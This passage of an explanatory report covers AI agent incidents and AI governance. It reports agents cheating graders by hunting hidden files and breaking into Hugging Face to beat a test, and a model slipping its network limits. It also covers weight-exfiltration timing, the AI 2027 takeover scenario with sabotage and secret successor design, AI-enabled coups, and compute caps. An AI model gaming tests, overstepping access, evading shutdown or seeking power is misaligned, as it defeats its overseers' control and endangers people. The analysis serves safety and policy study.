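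The investigators used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyze the agents' records. They used about $400,000 worth of it, and it wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. They could not have done the work in six days without it. But Sol made mistakes that took them some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. Some of the attackers had also been copies of Sol, and although the investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, they were not confident that they would have detected one.

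A different model would be a more independent checker, though models trained on similar data may miss the same problems. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

Chan and colleagues also fear that a flawed system could "poison" its successors, even without planning to. During one training run that led to the internal model, OpenAI's agents increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and probing the system around them. The training process reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to do the same in July. A model with such habits might write the practice tasks and graders for the next model. If it left in a loophole that it would have used itself, the next model could earn rewards by using it, and would learn to cheat too.

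Agents can also leave behind things that later agents can use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test in which another internal model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. The model did not need to repeat the earlier agents' work or have any contact with them.

### Stopping agents that have no bodies

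An agent without a body cannot physically stop anyone from turning off its computer. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. The attack had largely died down by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. The agents could send commands to other companies' servers, but their models ran on OpenAI's chips, so the commands stopped when those runs ended.

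OpenAI later quarantined the internal model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This has no equivalent for human hackers, who would keep their skills and memories after losing their computers.

Halting agents quickly depends on someone noticing the problem and on the shutdown mechanism working. On 20 September another of OpenAI's internal models, which was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web, found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

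IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company halted training, evaluation and most tool use for its most capable models until it had checked the repair and attacked the system further to find other gaps. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved.

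In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it now trains frontier models without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In September, that system would have cut the time from the model's escape to the shutdown from nearly three hours to about 19 minutes. Most of those 19 minutes would have been spent noticing the problem, so detecting it sooner would help much more than stopping the output faster.

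#### If a model copies itself

The delay matters most if a model tries to copy its weights to computers its developer does not control. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection carries 10 gigabits a second, a full copy takes about 27 minutes. About 2% of the file could leave in 35 seconds, and about 70% in 19 minutes. A company can gain time by limiting how fast data can leave its network. At a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take almost two days.

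Once a complete copy of a model has left its developer's computers, the developer's halt system no longer works on it. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems could form persistent networks outside their operators' computers. Such a network would still need chips and electricity from people, who could cut it off if they knew where it was. Cutting it off is straightforward if it occupies one data centre, but if it is spread across thousands of rented machines, their owners have to find the right ones or switch off many innocent customers. An escaped model would also have to find enough suitable chips and pay for them or steal access, which gives people more chances to notice it.

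A developer's off switch also doesn't work on a model that somebody else is running. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. People could then run similar agents on their own machines, and some might not want to stop them.

#### If stopping is expensive

People may also decide not to use a working switch. In July, OpenAI paused some evaluations after the outage but let them restart within days, before it understood what the agents had been doing. Neither investigation attributes this to commercial pressure, though such pressure would encourage the same mistake.

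OpenAI's new safety monitoring already takes about 20% of compute, according to The Next Web. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb for labour and compute, losing a fifth of the chips for experiments would slow research by about 10%. If AI also did all the research labour on the same chips, labour would fall by a fifth too, and research would slow by 20%. A company might accept that slowdown if its rivals did too. But in August, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading for stock market listings, OpenAI paused some training and Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

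Switching off agents also becomes more disruptive as AI takes over the research. A company whose staff do most of the work can switch off its agents for a week and carry on more slowly, but if agents do all of it, switching them off stops the research. Managers would then have a stronger reason to treat an alert as a false alarm.

OpenAI has tried to remove some of that discretion. For the most severe alerts, its staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible rule, and OpenAI did accept an expensive pause in September. But OpenAI set the rule itself and can relax it when it becomes inconvenient.

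### Could automated safety research keep pace?

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Companies also need models that don't try to break out, and ways to check that a model won't try. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up this research too.

AI is well suited to some of the work. OpenAI's strongest models now continually test its containment, and success is easy to recognise because a model either gets out or doesn't. OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise the systems around them during ExploitGym. When it gave a model the instructions and surrounding program that ChatGPT normally uses, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100. Agents could use such a test to try thousands of variations and keep the ones that work.

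Monitoring may improve in the same way. OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on these evaluations. The company later ran the current version on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but it doesn't reliably show how well monitoring would work in the next incident, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring after studying this one and these agents made little effort to hide their reasoning.

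That is also the main difficulty with automating safety research. A model under pressure to score well may learn to pass the test without becoming any safer, just as the agents in July tried to satisfy a grader without solving the task. Anthropic's agents scored high on supervising stronger models, but that result did not clearly carry over to a production model. If people cannot check the safety results that AI produces, they are relying on the honesty of the systems they are trying to assess.

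Some safety work also cannot go faster just because AI development does. Suppose AI makes both capabilities research and safety research four times as fast, so that a new model arrives every three months instead of every year. Safety researchers would get as much done per model as before, but staff would have only three months to understand the results, investigate warning signs and decide whether to continue. At OpenAI, almost eight weeks passed between first seeing the message board and receiving the alert that led it to discover the break-in.

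A company could make up for this by giving safety a larger share of its agents and chips, or by waiting until people had caught up. Neither requires a new discovery, so both are more dependable than hoping that safety research will accelerate faster. But both would also lose the company time against its rivals, and automated research increases the progress lost with each week of delay.

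## AI 2027 and its critics: could anyone take power with software alone?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to beat a test, not to gain power. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) imagines a far more capable AI that wants power and gets it. In the scenario, people lose control in the same month that AI overtakes the best humans at every mental task, and at that point the AI has no robot workforce.

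*AI 2027* was written to be as specific as possible while staying plausible, so many of its details are bound to be wrong. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland recalled giving the particular goals the AI has in the scenario a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. In a second ending, the leading company slows down and people survive. Lifland said even this ending depends on luck. The team had tried to write one with a longer slowdown but could not make the international politics believable.

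### From automated code to robot factories

The leading company in the scenario is OpenBrain, a fictional American firm. Its closest Chinese rival, helped by a model it stole from OpenBrain, is a few months behind. The events below are from the ending that the authors thought more likely.

| Date | What AI can do | What people and factories do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Makes algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast | People still do most of the research |
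| March 2027 | Writes code better than any person; algorithms improve 4 times as fast | Engineers manage teams of AI coders |
| September 2027 | Does all AI research better than any person; algorithms improve 50 times as fast | Researchers can barely follow the work |
| December 2027 | Beats the best people at every mental task | Senior officials start relying on its advice |
| 2028 | Designs robots and directs their construction | Workers build factories that make a million robots a month by the end of the year |
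| Mid-2030 | Runs an economy that no longer needs people | AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain loses control of its AI systems over the last four months of 2027. In September, its researchers find signs that its best system, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety research. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, partly because OpenBrain's Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests.

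By December, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military leaders. It could attempt an open coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it makes itself useful instead. *AI 2027* calls December "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

To bring about that loss of control, Agent-5 needs only the chips that OpenBrain already owns and the trust of the people around it. Robots matter only afterwards, because the AI will not kill the people who run its power stations until machines can replace them.

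Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that the AI waits because it loses little by doing so and wants to be very sure it can survive alone. He conceded that it was "a bit of a weird combination" for the AI to be so sure of its control while having such doubts about its factories. The authors had not thought much about the exact timing. Lifland also puts the chance that such an AI would kill everyone below 50%, since it would give up very little by keeping people alive.

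### How the authors' dates have moved

The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for these events when they published the scenario, but their median forecasts were later. Lifland's median for an AI that could do all of a company's coding was 2030. In July 2025 they corrected their model, which moved its median for that milestone back by a year and a half.

In 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo began comparing the scenario with what had happened. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, automated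 coding would arrive in mid-2027 instead of March 2027, as in the scenario.

The August update also lists some predictions that had not come true. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, but this had not happened. AI companies' security was weaker than the authors had expected, and public concern about AI had not changed in the survey the authors were using to track it.

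METR's report on Anthropic then brought the forecast dates forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated in November that if METR was right, AI was already speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. All of them now expect that some time in 2027 a company would rather keep its research AIs than the best human researchers, unless someone deliberately slows development. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano went further, predicting that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

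These revisions depend heavily on METR's uncertain estimate that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. METR's estimate is only 1.4 times the earlier pace when other developers' models are included, and using that figure would erase much of the five-month lead over the scenario.

A takeover also requires abilities that METR did not measure. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Lifland and colleagues see a 35–65% chance of AI matching top experts at almost every mental task by the end of 2027. Tadepalli objects that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. It gives no reason for people to change their minds if they already believed that a lack of data would make it hard for AI to learn other kinds of work. In AI 2027, Agent-5 wins by being good at politics, but a company could automate its research without producing an AI that has this skill.

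### Power before robots

An AI without a body could try to gain power by hacking, earning money, persuading, hiring or deceiving people, and offering governments something they want. It could do this from inside the company that built it or from computers elsewhere.

Lifland thinks escaping would usually be a mistake for an AI. The leading companies control most of the suitable chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the ones still inside. An AI that stayed would keep access to the company's chips and gain influence over managers and officials as they came to rely on its advice.

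Agent-5 in *AI 2027* mostly does ordinary lobbying. It gives good advice, leaves out inconvenient arguments and trades favours, and the scenario does not assume that it can talk anyone into anything. *AI 2027* even suggests that the story would work if Agent-5 were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist. It is hard to believe that such skill would be enough by itself, because thousands of lobbyists already work in Washington and none of them runs the country. But Agent-5 has more access than any lobbyist, because it advises the company, the army and the president at the same time and reads all of the company's internal messages. If its plan is plausible, it is mainly because of this access and only partly because of its persuasiveness.

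Hacking would help an AI steal money, find material for blackmail or copy itself. It would be less useful for keeping power, since people can often restore a hacked service within hours or days.

If an AI earned $10 million a month from remote work, it could pay 1,000 people $10,000 each to rent buildings, carry parcels and run laboratory equipment, and none of them would need to know who was paying. These contractors could do narrow jobs like these, but they could not hold a country against its army.

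An AI would need governments to cooperate with it to gain that kind of power, and rivalry between governments could give them a reason to do so. In AI 2027, Agent-5 tells American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, and promises better ones. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special zones where AI plans the factories and high salaries attract the workers. Lifland mentions that an AI might also offer its services to a country with enough chips to run it, or deliberately let China steal it. In another writer's scenario, an AI releases a disease and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help.

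Each of these plans relies on people cooperating, so each could fail if people talked to one another. For example, the two governments could compare what their AIs had told them. In *AI 2027*, the AIs reach an understanding with each other before the governments do.

### Would the world notice first?

Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether a company could build an AI capable of taking over before AI had transformed the chip industry. They call an AI takeover-capable if it would have more than a 25% chance of taking over, alone or with human partners, in a world where nobody else had powerful AI. They count the chip industry as transformed if AI's labour or earnings raise chip production to more than ten times its existing trend.

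The order matters because a company can't multiply the world's chip production in secret. If OpenAI had to lend its AI workers to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print advanced chips, everyone would see that AI had become enormously useful. New chip plants would take years to build, which would slow OpenAI down. ASML and the Dutch government could also demand a say in what OpenAI did next.

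Ryan Greenblatt thinks there is about a 75% chance that a company could skip this step, assuming AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, and about a 60% chance that one would. His estimate for a powerful software feedback loop is only about 50%, because a company might also skip the step in other ways. It could make one large algorithmic breakthrough, or get a single jump in research speed that later stalled, like the one McGrew expects. It could also buy chips from plants that now make them for phones. AI took up about 15% of the most advanced production at the chipmaker TSMC when Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, so its share could double twice more and still leave spare capacity.

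One reader replied that algorithms, chips and spending have always grown together, with chips the slowest of the three. There is no obvious reason for algorithms to pull ahead just as AI becomes able to take over. Whitfill and Wu's results are also relevant, because the 60% figure is too high if research needs ever more near-frontier experiments. Greenblatt's figures are personal judgements, which he thought he might change.

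Another reader objected that today's models might already meet the definition, since a company guaranteed to be the only one with AI would have a huge advantage even with those models. Greenblatt then proposed a better test, under which an AI is takeover-capable if known human institutions could no longer prevent a takeover by acting within a few months. The answer then depends largely on how quickly governments and companies could respond once they knew.

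### An AI that still needs people

An AI that gained power before it had robots would still depend on people to mine its materials, repair its power stations and run its chip plants. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when this dependence will end. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI, which could keep expanding even if every person died, is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

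Lee and Cotra disagree partly about robots and partly about knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks restarting the world's chip plants could then take decades, because so much of what the workers know is unwritten. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that an AI that learned quickly could work out the rest by trial and error, doing the job badly at first.

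Whether an AI could take power depends partly on how many people it still needs to keep it running. Cotra guesses that today's AI relies on tens of millions. If the number is 30 million, AI would still need 300,000 people once machines do 99% of the work, and 3,000 once they do 99.99%. Cotra thinks needing only thousands of people is dangerous because an AI could find that many willing helpers or coerce them.

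Lee doubts that the number would fall so low, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. He accepts that an AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse. Some would probably agree if the pay was good, and they might not know that the instructions came from an AI acting for itself.

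#### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that a sufficiently intelligent AI would end up in charge. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They call superintelligence, as usually imagined, incoherent.

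Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the central step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which splits intelligence into capability and power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. A brilliant prisoner has a lot of capability but very little power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans became powerful mainly by using tools and that AI is one more tool, so the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI, rather than people without it. They expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI systems.

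Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a high score on a test is not power. But power does not require a body either. A president changes the world mostly by giving instructions that other people carry out, and an AI whose advice officials always followed would have the same kind of power. So the argument depends on whether organisations keep making decisions themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they will.

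*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. The July break-in gives this reply some support, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time but did not know it needed to.

Competition could also weaken people's control even if no AI rebels. An AI works more slowly when a person checks every step, so a company or army that fears losing to a rival has a reason to drop the checks. In *AI 2027*, AIs gain most of their power this way. Narayanan and Kapoor's future is possible, but people would have to keep choosing to check AI's work even though it slows them down.

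### Does dependence prevent a takeover or postpone it?

A ruler can control people while depending on their work, as every dictator has depended on farmers, engineers and soldiers. That dependence becomes a weakness when those people refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, troops supporting the politician Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin. Millions of workers went on strike, officials refused to carry out orders, and Kapp's government collapsed after four days.

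Kapp's opponents went on strike because they knew a coup was under way. In *AI 2027*, workers would see no coup to strike against, because elected politicians still hold office and the AI's advice seems to be working. A power station engineer who didn't know anything was wrong would go to work as usual, probably for better pay than before.

Refusing also gets harder as people come to rely on the AI. If it ran hospitals, payments and food deliveries, switching it off would hurt people immediately, while the danger from leaving it on would still be uncertain. The AI also would not need everyone's help, since if some countries refused to work for it, it could offer more to the others.

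But waiting is risky for the AI too. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a model cannot wait three years for robots unless its successor shares its goals. In AI 2027, Agent-4 solves this problem by designing Agent-5 to share its goals, with 300,000 copies of Agent-4 doing the research at 60 times human speed.

This may be too convenient, because if people find it hard to give an AI the goals they want, an AI might find it hard too. Lifland replies that Agent-4 could put perhaps a thousand times as much effort into the problem as people had. Its task might also be easier, because it might only have to copy goals that an AI already has.

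Lifland thinks escaping makes the most sense for an AI that could not control its successor, because it would lose by staying as well. So dependence on people does not always make an AI wait. It could also lead the AI to try to escape early and clumsily, while people could still stop it, and that attempt would serve as a warning.

As long as an AI depends on tens of millions of workers, it has a strong reason to keep them alive and fairly content, but it could still make all the important decisions. In *AI 2027*, two and a half years pass between the loss of control and the killings. People could use that time only if they found out what had happened and still had some computers, weapons or institutions that the AI did not run.

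### People who already have armies

A human leader does not have to wait for robots, because soldiers, police and officials already follow the leader's orders. AI would help the leader most by making it matter less whether those people agree.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and some refuse. AI could remove this obstacle in several ways. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems that obey no one else. The head of an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to him or her, then sell them to the army. A small group could also keep the most capable model for itself and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons better than anyone else.

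The physical lag means nobody can yet replace an army with robots, so soldiers can still refuse to fire on a crowd. But much of the work of government happens on computers. AI could do the jobs of analysts, censors and the clerks who process arrest warrants, any of whom might otherwise object or talk to a journalist. It could also read every army officer's messages and identify the officers most likely to refuse an order, so that a leader could dismiss them first. A leader who already commanded a human army would therefore need fewer people to cooperate, even without robots.

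A secret loyalty would also spread whenever the software was copied. If a hundred government offices ran copies of one model, whoever had corrupted it would have a hundred agents in place without recruiting anyone. But somebody would have to train the loyalty into the model without colleagues noticing, and the loyalty would have to stay hidden through every test.

Chan and colleagues warn that outside checks would weaken too. A regulator with 50 staff and last year's public model might have to oversee a company with millions of AI experts. The company could answer every question with a thousand pages that the regulator had no time to check. It could also find the weakest point in any new rule before it took effect.

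Secrecy would make this worse. In *AI 2027*, only OpenBrain's leaders, its security staff, the team working on the model and a few dozen officials are supposed to know what Agent-2 can do. As AI took over the research, fewer people would need to know, so fewer could leak or resign in protest. A leak does reach the New York Times in October 2027, and it leads the government to set up the committee, which then votes to carry on.

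### Why the owners of chips would benefit most

Better software makes every chip more useful, so it helps those who have the most chips. It gives no extra computing power to a newcomer who has good ideas but no chips. Suppose one company has 2 million chips and another has 1 million. If both get software that is ten times as efficient, they can do as much as 20 million and 10 million of the old chips. The ratio between them stays the same, but the gap grows from 1 million to 10 million.

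The ratio would also grow if the larger company used its extra capacity for research. In the scenario, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, and China has 10%. OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 25 times as fast as they would without AI, and its Chinese rival's are improving 10 times as fast.

At such speeds, even a short head start produces a large lead in capability. By September, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a rival two months behind lacks more than eight years of progress at the old pace. The lead would be much smaller if a shortage of chips slowed progress or if the software loop weakened.

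Lifland suggests that trade could concentrate chips further. Suppose an hour on a chip is worth $10 to the leader, whose AI is better, and $2 to another company. If the leader buys the hour for $5, both companies profit, but the second gives up its chance of catching up.

If AI self-improvement required new chips, power would be spread more widely. The leading company would need ASML's machines, TSMC's plants, electricity from other firms and building permits from governments, and each of these companies and governments could ask for something in return. A company that could improve its AI far enough using the chips it already owned would not have to bargain with any of them.

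### What works against concentration

Lifland thinks several companies at about the same level would be much safer than a single leader. No company would be the only one with influence over the government, and each could use its own AI to watch the others' AIs for dangerous behaviour. Models and methods also spread to rivals, which shortens any lead. But competing AIs might cooperate instead of exposing each other, as the American and Chinese systems do in *AI 2027*.

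Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies train their models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect them for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with more than one branch of government. If a president's office had a model that could draft a persuasive legal case in minutes, the courts and the legislature would need an equally good model to examine that case.

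Inspection is the least dependable of these measures, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. A simpler precaution, which they also recommend, is for governments to buy AI from several independent companies. A secret loyalty in one company's model would affect only some of the government's systems, and models from other companies could check its work. This would cost more and be less convenient than using a single system, but governments already accept similar expense and inconvenience when they divide power between institutions.

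Some of these measures conflict with trying to win a race. In the scenario, the White House draws up plans to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors and hand them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50% and help it stay ahead of China. It would also remove the companies best able to notice if OpenBrain, or its AI, was lying.

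Security can also conflict with sharing, since every extra person who can copy a model might steal it. But people can use or test a model without being able to copy it, so a company could keep the weights under tight control and still let judges, legislators and outside inspectors work with the same system its own managers use.

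## Compute limits and development pauses: what governments and companies can still control

The companies with the most chips have the most to gain from a loop in which AI improves its own software. Chips are also the part of AI development that governments can most easily find and count, so many rules for advanced AI are based on computing power. Better software is weakening some of these rules, but others should keep working because AIs that do research still have to run on chips.

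### Why governments count chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for regulating chips. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A government can keep chips away from someone, whereas anybody can copy an algorithm. Chips are also easy to count, and very few companies can supply the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, and nobody can make them without TSMC and ASML. The paper already listed better algorithms among the limits of this approach.

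A compute threshold places extra duties on a developer if training a model takes more than a set number of operations (additions and multiplications). The developer counts the operations and can estimate the total before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model for serious risks, reduce them, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because it scores well on benchmarks or has many business users, and it can change the threshold.

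California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A state agency must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update these definitions.

Neither law forbids training a model above the threshold. The threshold only determines which developers must do the safety work and paperwork.

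### How better software erodes a threshold

Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months as the time in which better software halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 6.3 in a year (2.67 halvings), so a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.6 × 10^25 a year from now.

The table continues the calculation. It assumes that each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second.

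| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed for a three-month training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 3 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 120 |

After about 15 months, a developer could build the model with fewer than 10^25 operations. The model would then trigger neither law unless the European Commission designated it separately, even though a model with the same abilities would have triggered both laws earlier.

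The 15-month estimate could be far off. Epoch AI's range for software progress runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, so a tenfold fall could take anywhere from 7 to 40 months. The fall may also be slower for small developers, because some improvements help less in small training runs. But if AI made software progress ten times as fast, the same fall would take about six weeks, and no legislature could revise a number that often.

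A fixed threshold still covers the leading companies, because they keep training larger models, but it misses developers who reach the same abilities a year or two later with far fewer chips. That gap is acceptable if the state only wants to monitor the best-funded companies, but serious if it wants to know about every model that could help someone attack a power grid. A regulator could lower the threshold about sixfold every year to keep up, but by the third year it would apply to training runs that many universities could afford.

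Both laws count some of the work that follows the main training run. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the AI Act also includes generating artificial training data. Neither law counts gains that need no further training, such as letting a finished model think for longer or giving it better tools. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) examined improvements of both kinds and found that most raised benchmark scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. At the current pace, a fivefold gain equals about ten months of software progress.

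For a software loop, the largest omission from training thresholds is the compute used to run models that do research. Suppose a company generates 10 trillion tokens a day, as Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI can, and its model does 200 billion operations per token, or 2 × 10^24 operations a day. If the company used all of this capacity for AI research, the research would use 10^26 operations every 50 days. None of these operations would count towards a training threshold unless their output was used as training data.

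### Capping the chips used for research

A government or company could instead limit how many chips go into making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap of 15% of a company's compute. In its example of a company today, research on capabilities takes 64%, serving customers takes 19%, and research that doesn't improve capabilities takes 4%. The company would move the chips over the cap to serving customers, safety research and checks for misuse, so it would not have to switch any off.

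How much this would slow the company depends on how much of the research AI does. Going from 64% to 15% leaves the company with slightly less than a quarter of its research chips. If people do all the thinking and only experiments lose chips, research would run at about half its earlier pace by Greenblatt's rule of thumb (0.23^0.45 is 0.52). If AI does all the thinking, the cap reduces the number of AI researchers as well as experiments, because both use the same chips.

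A chip cap therefore slows the loop even if AI researchers hardly need experiments. In the simple growth equation with λ = 1, the number of AI researchers falls to a quarter, so every doubling of software quality takes about 4.3 times as long. The first doubling would take 19 months instead of 4.5. But the cap doesn't change r, so a loop that would have sped up without the cap still speeds up, only later.

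The cap is more effective if research also needs ever more computing power for experiments, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle. In that case, better software can't make up for the missing experiments, and the self-improvement loop may die out early. The company could still run as many near-frontier experiments by training smaller models, but it would lose the gains from scale.

Anthropic's recent growth offers some indirect evidence that chips matter. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If researchers became 2.5 times as productive, research would go 2.5 times as fast if their compute also grew 2.5 times, but only 1.7 times as fast if it stayed the same. Allowing for this,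 Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half and concludes that rules should restrict research compute. The argument depends on how many chips Anthropic added, which Tadepalli infers largely from the incentive.

A percentage cap allows more research compute as a company's total compute grows. If the total triples every year, a 15% share for researchers triples too, and after about 16 months they would have as many chips as before the cap. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

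### What to do before the bottleneck is measured

Policy should look different depending on how badly AI research needs chips for experiments.

| Policy | If research needs ever more chips | If AI researchers can manage with few |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on training compute | Erodes slowly, because software improves slowly without more chips | Erodes fastest just when the loop speeds up |
| Cap on research chips | Slows research and may stop the loop | Slows research, but the loop still speeds up |
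| Limits on selling chips to rivals | Could hold a rival back for years | Hold it back less, because good algorithms make up for missing chips |
| Waiting for clear evidence of acceleration | Risky, but there may be years to respond | Very risky, because there may be only months |

In the first case, a government could rely mostly on counting chips and controlling who buys them. In the second, it would also have to control what companies do with chips they already own and how soon they use a new model to develop its successor. It would need to protect algorithms from theft too, because a thief could run them on chips the cap doesn't cover.

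Some measures are worth taking whether the compute bottleneck turns out to be strong or weak. Governments need to know how much computing power each company uses to make AI more capable. Companies can assess a model's risks before using it internally, guard its weights and practise switching it off. Research caps slow progress in both cases, so they are a better bet than training thresholds while the evidence is this poor.

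Overestimating the bottleneck would do more harm than underestimating it. If a government prepares for a fast loop and the bottleneck turns out to be strong, it has paid for audits and drills it did not urgently need. If it relies on a strong bottleneck and is wrong, it may have only months to build an inspection system that normally takes years. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that governments have to prepare their responses before an explosion starts, because it would move faster than ordinary policymaking.

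### Seeing and stopping automated research

Enforcing a cap on research requires checking what the chips are doing. A large training run is fairly easy to recognise because it uses thousands of chips together for months. AI systems doing research are harder to identify because they are copies of a model reading and writing tokens, like the copies that answer customers' questions. An inspector who measured only a data centre's electricity use might not be able to tell the two apart.

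Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. AI systems and human staff would sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Each report would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects the company had counted as unrelated to capabilities, so outsiders could judge whether the labels were fair.

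The logs would also record which agent started each job, so an auditor could trace an experiment back through several agents to the person who requested it.

A company could still cheat by renting chips elsewhere under another name or by labeling capabilities research as safety research. Some research is both, since a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. In the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that basic logging would not stop companies determined to get around it. They think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with a 15% cap could actually use 21%, which is 40% more than the rules permit. A cap with that much error would be weaker but still worth having.

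Chan and colleagues recommend more oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, and procedures agreed in advance with their operators for stopping particular workloads. If an agent running experiments starts attacking other computers, the operator can stop that job without interrupting a hospital that uses the same data centre. Stopping one workload is much easier to justify than shutting down the whole data centre, which a regulator would hesitate to do and the company would have good reasons to oppose.

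The operator needs a way to identify the right job within minutes and the authority to stop it without waiting for a court. The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's later pause showed how much time people can lose identifying the job. Chan and colleagues also suggest requiring companies to run some tests and research systems on isolated networks, so that a misbehaving agent has no connection through which to copy itself or attack anyone.

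Countries would need similar evidence from each other before they agreed to slow down together. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, proposes an international effort to delay superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) gives 2040 as the target date. No government would keep to such a plan for long if it suspected its rival was secretly running automated AI researchers at full speed. Training thresholds alone could not reassure it, because a country could stay below them and still run a software loop. Inspectors would have to check how data centres used their chips, and governments would be far more reluctant to permit that than a count of the chips.

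### Anthropic's six-week delay

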